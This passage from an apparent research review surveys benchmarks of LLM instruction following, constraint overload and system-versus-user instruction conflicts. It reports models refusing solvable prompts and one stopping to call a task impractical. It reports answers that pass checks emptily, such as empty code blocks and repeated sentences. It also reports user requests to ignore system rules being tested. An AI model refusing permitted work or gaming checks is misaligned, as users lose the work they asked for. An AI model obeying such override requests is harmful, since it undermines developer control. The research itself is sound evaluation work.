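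Repeating the neglected condition is a simpler remedy, but it did not help in the 2024 paper's test on questions about celebrities, where Mistral 7B's hallucination rate rose from 80.6% to 82.7%. An earlier form of contrastive decoding lowered the rate to 65.3%. *ActiShade* (2026) adapts the detection step to questions that take several steps of reasoning. It adds random noise to parts of the question instead of removing tokens, because removal can break the chain of reasoning.

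### Inverse IFEval: instructions that go against training

The experiments so far concern facts. A prompt can also ask for a *behaviour* that is rare in training, such as answering incorrectly on purpose. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, collected 1,012 such requests, half in English and half in Chinese. They started from the conventions that human annotators follow when they write example answers for training, and reversed them to get eight types of request. Some examples:

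- Give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a list or separate paragraphs.
- Answer in three sentences with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third.
- Answer ten easy questions, but get only five of them right.
- Choose the right answer to a sum when none of the options is right. Two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, so they make 1,520 in 20 days, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model should point this out.

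Language models marked the answers, with a different judge for each type of request, and agreed with human experts 98% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English at 75.7%, followed by o3-mini at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 73.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models do now.

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, shows the separate effects of size and reasoning. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer:

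| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, without thinking | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, without thinking | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 49.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 54.2% | 70.6% |

Larger models did better, which is the opposite of the trend in the law of overshadowing. Thinking helped even more than size, and the small model with thinking beat the large one without it. But on the flawed English questions, like the one about televisions, thinking lowered the large model's score from 34.8% to 5.9%. Presumably the model used the extra reasoning to make one of the wrong options fit.

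Conventional instruction tests can miss these weaknesses. The original IFEval uses ordinary requests, such as a minimum length. Of the 15 models ranked, Qwen3 235B with thinking turned off came fifth on that test but last on *Inverse IFEval*.

A low score doesn't prove that a habit from training interfered, though. Getting exactly five of ten questions right takes planning and counting, and a model might be bad at either. To isolate the habit's effect, researchers need to know that the model can do the task and then change only the instruction.

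### Knowing the answer and giving a different one

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) altered the instructions for three familiar tasks. The model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or return twice the answer to a maths problem. Each input appeared once with the usual instruction and once with the altered one, and each instruction had three wordings.

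Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR. Let $y$ be the original right answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer under the usual instruction and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ its answer under the altered one. Then

$$\text{IFFR} = \mathbb{P}(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y).$$

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the right one for 60 of those 80. Its IFFR is 60/80, or 75%. The 20 questions it originally got wrong don't count, because the model could get them wrong again without following the instruction.

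The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, with thinking switched off. The table shows average failure rates over the three wordings for five of their nine datasets:

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
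| Financial news (FinancialPhraseBank) | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith) | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The smallest models kept doing the usual task almost every time, while the largest usually changed their answers. On financial news, the smallest model could already identify the sentiment correctly 93.4% of the time but didn't reverse it, so competence can't explain the difference there.

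The failure rates of medium-sized models depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On financial news, the 9B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it almost always followed one version and almost never followed another. A test with a single wording could have shown either result.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A model told to double its answer can go wrong in many ways, but IFFR counts only returning the original answer as a failure. If the original answer is 12 and the model returns 20 instead of 24, IFFR doesn't count the error, although the model hasn't followed the instruction. The 2B model solved only about 6% of the original MultiArith problems, so its rate of 21.5% was computed from roughly 11 problems per wording. The rise from 5.2% to 17.7% between the two largest models is more reliable and shows that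 size doesn't always help.

Farajidizaji and Raina tell the model in the prompt that the usual answer is unwanted, whereas an altered riddle comes with no such warning, so the model has to detect the changed word unaided. Large models seem to have become good at following an explicit request to depart from their usual answer, but they may still miss a change that the prompt doesn't point out.

A test with altered soccer rules supports the first half of that claim. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described penalty shootouts and changed the rules, for example by having a team score when it misses. When the prompt gave only the rules and the match commentary, both reasoning models got every match right under all seven sets of rules. The seven non-reasoning models that the researchers grouped as "expensive" averaged 93.7% with the normal rules and 84.6% when misses counted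 as goals. The lowest score on these prompts was 48%, for Gemma 2 27B when misses counted as goals.

With three solved matches added as examples, the reasoning models scored between 88% and 100%, but Gemma fell to 7% when misses earned points. Gemma also fell from 81% to 37% under the normal rules, so the strange rules can't be the whole reason. The researchers drew these prompts from the harder half of the original questions, which probably explains part of the drop.

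Albright and colleagues caution that the errors may be due to chance rather than the influence of real soccer. They found that models tended to be less certain when they were wrong. A more direct way to distinguish the two explanations would be to count how often the wrong answers named the losing team as the winner. Each team takes five shots, so the team with more misses always has fewer hits, and a model that used the normal rule would make this error in every match that wasn't a draw.

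### How far the parallel with images goes

The imbalance experiments are the closest parallel. In both the tests with pianos and submarines and Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning, researchers set the ratio of common to rare examples themselves, and imbalance made failures more frequent.

To correct the neglect, CoDA compares a prompt with and without the neglected token, much as Delta-K does for image models. Repeating the neglected word did not reliably fix the problem in language models or image models.

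The parallel is weaker for the castle and the coaster. The likely cause there is visual homogeneity, and none of these text experiments varied how alike the common examples were while keeping their number fixed. They did vary frequency, but frequency probably predicts the wrong dominant object for that prompt. Comparing the length of a shared phrase with the size of an object in a picture would also be only an analogy.

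The altered tasks correspond to a different image failure, the one in which a glass replaced the tea cup. When a model is told to choose a wrong option and chooses the right one, nothing else in the prompt calls for the right answer. The model is following a habit instead of the request.

It is also unknown whether language models and image models fail through the same mechanism. In image models, researchers have traced some missing objects to competition for attention during denoising. Zhang and colleagues studied language models' training data and output probabilities but left their internal representations for future work. Their results therefore can't show whether "North Korea" takes attention away from "singer" or "singer" loses its influence elsewhere in the network.

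## What happens when a language model must meet many constraints at once?

Many prompts set several constraints on one answer, such as length, layout and wording. Language models usually meet some of them, but the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly as the list grows. The rate of decline depends on the kind of constraint. GPT-5.5 missed at least one of seven varied constraints more than half the time, but in another test it included 99% of 5,000 required words in a report.

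### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

In August 2026, Vasileva released Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which gives 15 models between one and 12 constraints at a time. Its 36 types of constraint include an exact word count, a forbidden letter, a bullet list, and sentences whose first letters spell a given word. A program checks every constraint, so the results don't depend on a judge model that might also lose track of a long list. Another program combines the constraints at random and discards combinations in which constraints contradict each other.

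With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met each constraint about 41% of the time and all eight together only 5.7% of the time. The per-constraint pass rate for $k$ constraints closely follows

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added constraint lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to 12 were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

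GPT-5.5 did best, and its joint pass rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra, but neither these results nor the newer *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, covers them. In *ComplexIF*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on constraints checked by program, meeting all of them in 48.4% of conversations, although each conversation had only one to three.

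The set-up of Vasileva's test also lowered some scores. Most models could produce at most 4,096 tokens, and some used much of that on reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. The checking programs also made mistakes. Vasileva corrected most of the known ones, but one program still rejected some valid answers to an ordering puzzle. In a sample of its rejections, about 27% were wrong.

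### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that constraints fail almost independently of each other. If a model meets constraint $A$ with probability $p_A$, constraint $B$ with probability $p_B$ and both with probability $p_{AB}$, the correlation between them is

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

Across 601 pairs of constraints, the mean correlation between meeting one and meeting the other was 0.067. At that correlation, a model that meets each of two constraints half of the time would meet both 26.7% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between requiring an exact number of sentences and requiring the sentences' first letters to spell a given word, because a wrong number of sentences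 breaks both.

But full independence doesn't fit the averages. If a model met each of eight constraints 41% of the time, independently, it would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The actual figure, 5.7%, is about 70 times higher.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. A strong model contributes far more joint successes than its share of the average suggests:

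| Model | Pass rate with one constraint | Per-constraint pass rate with eight | Joint rate with eight, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 0.001% |
| Average of all 15 models | 70.7% | 40.8% | 1.5% |

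Calculating each model's joint rate and then averaging gives 1.5%, almost 20 times the first prediction. Weak correlations also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the average would rise to about 2.7% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

Differences between constraints can also raise the joint rate, but only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose a model always meets half of the constraint types and never meets the other half. If each of eight constraints is equally likely to be easy or hard, all eight are easy in 0.4% of prompts, the same rate as if the model had an independent 50% chance of meeting each constraint. If half of the prompts contain only easy constraints and half only hard ones, the joint rate is 50%. Vasileva's program discarded about 82% of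 the combinations of eight, so easy constraints may be somewhat grouped together in the rest.

Some models also fail most of a prompt's constraints at once by refusing to answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts, failing every constraint in them, and meets each constraint 90% of the time in the rest. Its per-constraint rate is 45%. Multiplying that rate across eight constraints predicts a joint rate of 0.17%, but the real joint rate is 0.5 × 0.9⁸, or 21.5%. The mean correlation would hardly reflect these linked failures, because Vasileva calculated each pair's correlation separately for every model and then took the median. A few models with strongly linked failures barely affect a median.

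Vasileva also found that models met all their constraints together more often than independence would predict, but that comparison exaggerates the difference for short prompts. It shows a gap of 26.4 percentage points even for prompts with only one constraint, where no dependence between constraints is possible. The prediction apparently used pass rates averaged over all prompt lengths, which are too low for short prompts. It is therefore fair to describe most pairs of constraints as nearly independent in a typical model, but not when all the models are pooled.

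### Competition or accumulated errors?

The joint pass rate, or the share of outputs that meet every constraint, can fall for two reasons as constraints are added. Errors may accumulate because each constraint has its own risk of failure, regardless of how many others there are. Or the constraints may compete, so that adding one makes the others harder to meet, and only this effect would resemble dominance.

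If adding constraints only adds chances to fail, the per-constraint pass rate should stay the same. The results of *ComplexIF* roughly fit this. As the number of constraints rose from one to three, the average rate of meeting all of them fell from 33.4% to 20.5% and then 12.5%, but the per-constraint rate stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%.

Accumulation alone doesn't explain Vasileva's results, because each constraint became harder to meet as more were added. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have met seven constraints together 89% of the time (0.984⁷), but it did so less than 50% of the time. Running out of tokens explains some of this decline, at least for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three when it had a larger output limit.

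Vasileva nevertheless concludes from the weak correlations that accumulation drives the collapse. If two constraints conflicted and the model sometimes met one and sometimes the other, their correlation would be negative. Only one of the 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05, which is good evidence against frequent trade-offs of this kind.

The correlations can't rule out other kinds of competition, though. Vasileva compared answers to prompts with the same number of constraints, so the correlations would miss a general burden that makes every constraint harder to meet. They would also miss consistent dominance. If a model always meets constraint A and always fails constraint B, neither result varies, so there is no correlation to calculate. A better test would measure how often a model meets B with and without A in the prompt, keeping the total number of constraints the same.

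*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present and covered the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with ten rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten, about 60% of its essays would still have been perfect with 80.

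Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five permanent rules are scored. Rules that a model can meet in a short list therefore fail in a long one, which accumulation can't explain. For instance, dozens of required words may make it hard to stay within the word count. The result is evidence that rules compete, but the number of rules changed along with their content, so it doesn't show that any particular rule dominates.

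### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's test, constraints on structure lost about 7.3% of their original pass rate with each added constraint, and lexical constraints (those on particular words and letters) lost about 3.6%. These are some of the individual results, averaged over the models:

| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Average pass rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
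| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid a certain letter | 47% | 51% |

Vasileva attributes the fragility of the most fragile constraints to the need to track them throughout the answer. A required word can go almost anywhere, and the constraint is met once the word appears. But an exact number of paragraphs depends on where the whole text ends, and any sentence can break a rule against repeating words.

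To test this, Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses. A text of 48 words instead of 50 scores about 0.96, although it fails the constraint. The gap between the average partial score and the pass rate was largest for constraints such as "no word used twice" (78.6% versus 28.4%). Constraints with larger gaps tended to decline faster (a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope).

Vasileva reads a large gap as a sign that the model understands the constraint but can't keep to it. The scores don't establish this, because most words in a short text are different anyway, so a model that ignored the rule would probably still get a lot of partial credit. The results for the forbidden letter don't fit the explanation either. Avoiding a letter requires attention to every word, but the models kept 95% of their original pass rate with eight or more constraints. When they failed, 70.6%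 of the first violations came in the first fifth of the text rather than towards the end.

A model can pass a constraint without doing what a user would want. In 82.4% of the answers that passed the constraint on code blocks, the blocks were empty. Another constraint required the sentences' word counts to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and revised, but was still off by one word in two of three pairs. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

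Constraints fail in a regular order, with models tending to miss structural constraints while still meeting word requirements. This looks a little like dominance, but structural constraints may simply be more likely to fail in any long list, whichever other constraints it contains. A separate set of impossible prompts, in which the model has to break one constraint, tests priorities more directly.

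### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. One, telling the model to plan before writing, made almost no difference. Each added constraint lowered the average per-constraint pass rate by 5.2% without a plan and 4.8% with one. With a plan, GPT-5.5's joint pass rate fell below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. Two of the models always followed the planning instructions, so a failure to plan doesn't fully explain the result.

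Asking a model to check and revise its own answer raised the joint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. This fits the idea that a second pass mostly fixes answers that were nearly right, which weaker models produce more often.

Retries helped more. Vasileva generated five answers to each prompt and counted it as solved if any one of them met every constraint. If a model has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

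$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. But if a model always solves the same 20% of prompts and never solves the rest, retries add nothing. The real models were in between: their largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 predicted for independent attempts. This was despite nearly all the answers having different wording.

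The same prompts therefore tend to fail repeatedly, but this points to dominance only if the same constraint fails each time.

Built-in reasoning seems to help more than an instruction to plan. In *ComplexIF*, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's joint rate from 22.3% to 37.6% and its average output from about 700 tokens to over 5,000. Without reasoning, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the joint rate by only about seven points.

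### Why the limits range from seven rules to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test with far longer lists. A model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. The best of 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, included 68% of the words when there were 500.

The models declined in three ways as the list of required words grew. The two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 required words and then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped early and levelled off at 7% to 15%. Most errors in long lists were complete omissions rather than near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 500 required words, o3 wrote a report of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be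 a required one.

Those limits are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test in May with newer models, which included all 500 words. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, then lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of them at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Beyond that, it sometimes stopped and wrote that the report was impractical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

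Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, set out to measure a model's limit using rules as similar as possible. Each rule replaces one word in a text with another, such as every "stone" with "river" (an invented example). A program can determine the correct result at every position, and because the text is meaningless, the model can't fall back on a typical sentence.

Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, an old model, on 642,430 replacements. He fitted curves relating the success rate to the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words to be replaced and other factors. From these he estimated that the model could handle about 37 to 38 rules at a 95% success rate, but only 18 or 19 when it had to replace every word. The limit therefore depends on how often the rules apply, even for identical rules.

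These tests count different things:

| Test | Rules | What counts as success | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | Structure, wording, arithmetic and puzzles | Every rule met | GPT-5.5 below 50% at 7 rules |
| Eliav | Five fixed rules, then required and banned words | Every rule met | Claude Sonnet 5 at 23.8% with 40 rules |
| Kutomanov | Word replacements | Share of replacements that are right | GPT-4o mini at 95% with 37 to 38 rules |
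| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Required words | Share of words included | Best 2025 model at 68% with 500 words |
| Arize | Required words | Share of words included | GPT-5.5 at about 99% with 5,000 words |

Results depend heavily on whether success means meeting most constraints or all of them. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50, so it fails the stricter standard. To have an even chance of including all of 500 words, a model would have to include each one 99.86% of the time, if failures were independent. Kutomanov's 95% is also less strict than it sounds, because a model with that success rate would get all of 37 independent replacements right only 15% of the time.

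But the standard explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 met each constraint 83.8% of the time in Vasileva's seven-constraint prompts, which is still far below the 99% of 5,000 words included in Arize's test. The rest of the difference probably comes from the constraints themselves. Including a word is among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's test, and one required word seldom interferes with another. Arize suggests that long lists of instructions in general have become practical, but its test supports this only for rules as simple as including a word.

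How answers are checked can also change the result. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) varied the number of instructions while keeping the task the same. According to Kutomanov's summary, with ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7% of answers, while a program passed 21.3%.

### Does the format of the prompt matter?

Eliav wrote the same rules as a markdown list, plain lines, continuous prose or a table, and put them either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. Once there were 80 rules, every combination produced perfect essays very rarely, if ever.

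No format gave the highest share of individual rules met for every model. Markdown and plain text usually gave similar results, though Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. Gemini Flash showed a larger gap, doing 18.1 points worse with prose than with plain lines at 40 rules. Many of its failed answers contained a fragment of rule-checking instead of an essay, so the prose format seems to have disrupted the whole answer rather than made particular rules easier to miss.

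Placement mattered more than format for most models, but the better placement varied by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku met by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

### Does it help to come first in the list?

Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and mostly returned to between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300. They conclude that models favour early instructions when they first start to have difficulty, and that errors are spread more evenly once the list is too long for them to handle.

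Some of that return probably comes from how the ratio is calculated. If a model misses 10% of the early words, the ratio can be as high as 10, but if it misses 60% of them, the ratio can't exceed 1.7. A ratio near 1 can therefore correspond to a substantial difference in error rates. Rates of 40% and 60%, for example, give a ratio of only 1.5.

Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found almost no effect of position in lists of up to 12. The average absolute correlation between position and success was 0.029, and its sign changed with the length of the list. This agrees with the IFScale results for short lists. In *ComplexIF*, models also met constraints from the first turn of a conversation as often as those from just before the final answer, at least in conversations of four to ten turns.

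Other evidence suggests that an average can hide real effects. Kutomanov reviews an experiment with lists of 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured early words and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Averaging across models could cancel out opposite biases like these, and Vasileva reports the effect of position by list length, not by model. Kutomanov also cites Jie Zeng and colleagues, who found that models did better when the hardest constraints came first. Shuffling would hide this effect too, because it puts hard and easy constraints in every position equally often.

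A constraint's position therefore probably matters little on average in a list of a dozen constraints and more in a list of 150. Moving a neglected constraint to the top may help one model and harm another, so a developer would have to test the change on the model they are using.

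## Which instruction gives way when instructions conflict or come in layers?

Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant on a language model and instructs it, in the system prompt, to answer only in plain text. A user then asks for a table comparing the price, weight and battery life of some phones. The model can't follow both instructions, and it should follow the developer's because it outranks the user's. Some recent models apply that ranking most of the time, while others nearly always follow the user's instruction.

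### The order of authority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were easy to manipulate because they often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and third parties, and proposed ranking these sources. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses a version of this ranking that puts the system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools, such as a web page the model has fetched. Many tests have no separate developer message, so the system message represents the developer's instructions.

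Guo and colleagues also write the ranking as a procedure. The model starts with the set of all possible answers and goes through the sources from the highest to the lowest. If $A$ is the set of answers still allowed and $S$ is the set that the next source accepts, then

$$A_{\text{new}} = A \cap S \ \text{ when } A \text{ and } S \text{ overlap, and } \ A_{\text{new}} = A \ \text{ when they don't.}$$

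The developer's rule excludes every answer that contains a table, so the model should ignore the user's request for one. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the rest of the user's message, because it treats everything a source asks for as one set. It is more sensible to apply the formula to each instruction separately, so the model should still compare price, weight and battery life, but in sentences.

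The ranking doesn't settle every case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. If our developer had written "use plain text unless the user prefers something else", the table would be correct.

### Priority, ability and forgetting

A model told to write in plain text may produce a table for reasons other than getting the priority of instructions wrong. It may be unable to keep to plain text, in which case it would produce tables even if nobody asked for one. It might also follow the rule at first and drift into tables many pages later, again unprompted. People call this forgetting, although the rule is still in the prompt and has only lost influence. In a failure of priority, the model follows the rule until the user asks for a table.

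In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) distinguished which instruction a model prioritizes from whether it can follow each one. They used 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. They tested each constraint alone, then put one in the system message and its opposite in the user's message, and finally put both in the user's message. They tested every pair in both directions.

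All eight models met a constraint at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 96% down to 10%, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest. An inability to meet the constraints can't explain that spread, and gradual forgetting can't either, because each test was a single exchange.

To measure how much authority the system message adds, the researchers also tested both constraints in the user's message. They took how often a model followed the system message's constraint in a conflict and subtracted how often it followed the same constraint when it came first in the user's message. The difference was +45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and −29 for Llama 3.1 8B, so moving a rule into the system message made Llama less likely to follow it. The difference was only +2 for Gemma 3 27B, probably because its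 chat format has no separate system role and merges the system text into the user's turn.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B just before it began its answer. A simple classifier using these activations predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts. The outcome was therefore largely determined before the model began to answer.

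They then shifted the activations towards "the system wins" on four of the conflicts, which raised the share of readable answers that followed the system from 13% to 53%. When the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, the share reached 85%, but when the roles were reversed, it stayed at zero. For this pair, the shift may just have pushed the model towards plain English, whoever had asked for it. For the pairs about lists and opening words, the shift had an effect whichever of the two instructions came from the system, which is better evidence that it affected priority.

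### When the user tells the model to drop the rule

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, August 2026) tested 16 models that accept images. Their benchmark, VSysBench, has 2,258 pairs, each combining a question about an image with a rule in the system message. In the aligned condition, the user's question is compatible with the rule. In the misaligned condition, the user also tells the model to ignore the rule. A judge model scores whether the answer follows the rule and whether it is correct.

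In the table, compliance covers all five categories of rule. The joint score covers only format rules, and an answer earns credit only if it is correct and follows the rule.

| Model | Compliance, aligned | Compliance, misaligned | Joint format score, aligned | Joint format score, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% | 19.1% | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 17.3% | 28.3 | 4.5 |
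| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% | 35.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% | 47.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% | 43.2 | 35.2 |

Qwen3-VL-32B's format score fell from 35.7 to 1.2 when the user's instructions contradicted the format rules. Its accuracy on the image questions, over all categories, fell only from 46.2% to 41.5%. The model therefore kept answering the questions but mostly stopped following the rules.

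GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't share this pattern. Their compliance barely changed, though their joint format scores fell by 8.0 and 14.4 points, respectively. GPT-5.4's score probably fell because its answers got worse while it kept following the rules. Its overall accuracy fell from 48.4% to 36.9%.

The larger Qwen models followed rules better than the smaller ones in the aligned condition and worse in the misaligned one. Yeo and Kim suggest that the larger models have learned to follow the latest instruction. The user's message always comes last in this test, so the results can't show whether the models favor it because it comes last or because it comes from the user. Even a polite personal excuse from the user lowered the 8B model's compliance from 55.1% to 25.5%.

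Adding a rule can lower task performance even when the instructions don't conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.1% on the image questions with a default system prompt, but 52.4% with a rule added in the aligned condition. Longer reasoning tended to raise joint scores for the GPT-5.4 models but often lowered them for the Claude models, especially in the misaligned condition.

GPT-5.1 wrote the rules and GPT-5-Mini judged the answers, which could favour OpenAI's models. Yeo and Kim checked some of the scores with other judges but don't rule out this bias. It is unlikely to explain Qwen3-VL-32B's collapse, since the same judge scored both conditions.

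### Preferences that ignore rank

A model can also break the hierarchy because it tends towards one kind of output, whoever asks for it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models from 2024 and six kinds of conflict, such as English against French, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The models met single constraints 75% to 91% of the time. When constraints conflicted, the average rate at which each model followed the system message ranged from 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini).

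To measure a model's own tendency, the researchers put both constraints in the user's message, with no ranking, and averaged over both orders. If $R_{c1}$ and $R_{c2}$ are the shares of answers that meet each constraint, then

$$\text{constraint bias} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}.$$

Suppose a model asked for both plain text and a table writes plain text in 60 of 100 answers, a table in 20 and an unusable mixture in the rest. Its bias is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5 towards plain text. In the tests, the bias was often larger than 0.5 in one direction or the other. All six models favoured lower case over capitals, more than ten sentences over fewer than five, and leaving keywords out over including them. Other biases varied between models. For example, Qwen favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300 words.

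A model's preference for one option, whoever requests it, resembles dominance in images, where the same element tends to win wherever it appears in the prompt. Swapping the roles can distinguish this preference from deference to the user. If a model writes a table when the user asks for one and the developer asks for plain text, the test is to swap the two requests. If the model still writes a table, it probably favours tables, but if it switches to plain text, it probably favours the user. Qwen followed the user in the language conflict whichever language the user chose.

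These models did much better when the prompt spelled out the ranking. Geng and colleagues labelled the constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow the first if they conflicted. With this guidance in the system message, Llama 3.1 70B followed the higher-ranked constraint 75.8% of the time, up from 14.2%. Guidance in the user's message worked slightly better, at 79.7%. The model could evidently apply a ranking, but separating the system and user messages did little to convey one.

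### What gives way when no answer can meet every constraint

Each of Vasileva's 444 prompts tests tendencies like these with unranked constraints that provably can't all be met. The table shows how often models met each side of five direct contradictions. The figures in brackets are pass rates when the same type of constraint appears alone in an ordinary prompt.

| Constraint kept more often | Met | Constraint given up more often | Met |
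|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% (98%) | Avoid a letter that those words contain | 0–7% (47%) |
| Use no digits | 84–91% (99%) | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% (49%) |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% (87%) | Make each sentence longer than the last | 7% (52%) |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% (86%) | Use no word twice | 2% (47%) |
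| Put items in order, all with an "r" in their names | 33% (65%) | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% (47%) |

Vasileva derives general rules from such results, such as that concrete inclusion beats abstract avoidance and that prohibition beats requirement. These two rules give opposite answers when a required word conflicts with a forbidden letter, so they don't predict much. The bracketed figures suggest a simpler rule, that models keep whichever constraint they meet more often when it stands alone. This holds in every row.

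The same explanation covers the last two rows. Vasileva finds these results surprising because success on chained sentences and ordering puzzles falls more than success on a letter ban when a prompt has many constraints. She suggests that a model plans more for the harder constraint and then keeps following it. But each result rests on only three prompts, and success on single constraints already predicts both.

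Extra constraints hardly changed which instruction models followed. When Vasileva added two to six compatible constraints to the conflict between including words and avoiding a letter, models still included the words 82% to 89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time. In 389 of the prompts, many constraints couldn't all be met, and models again followed the easy ones. They avoided a forbidden word at least 90% of the time but hit an exact word count at most 7% of the time.

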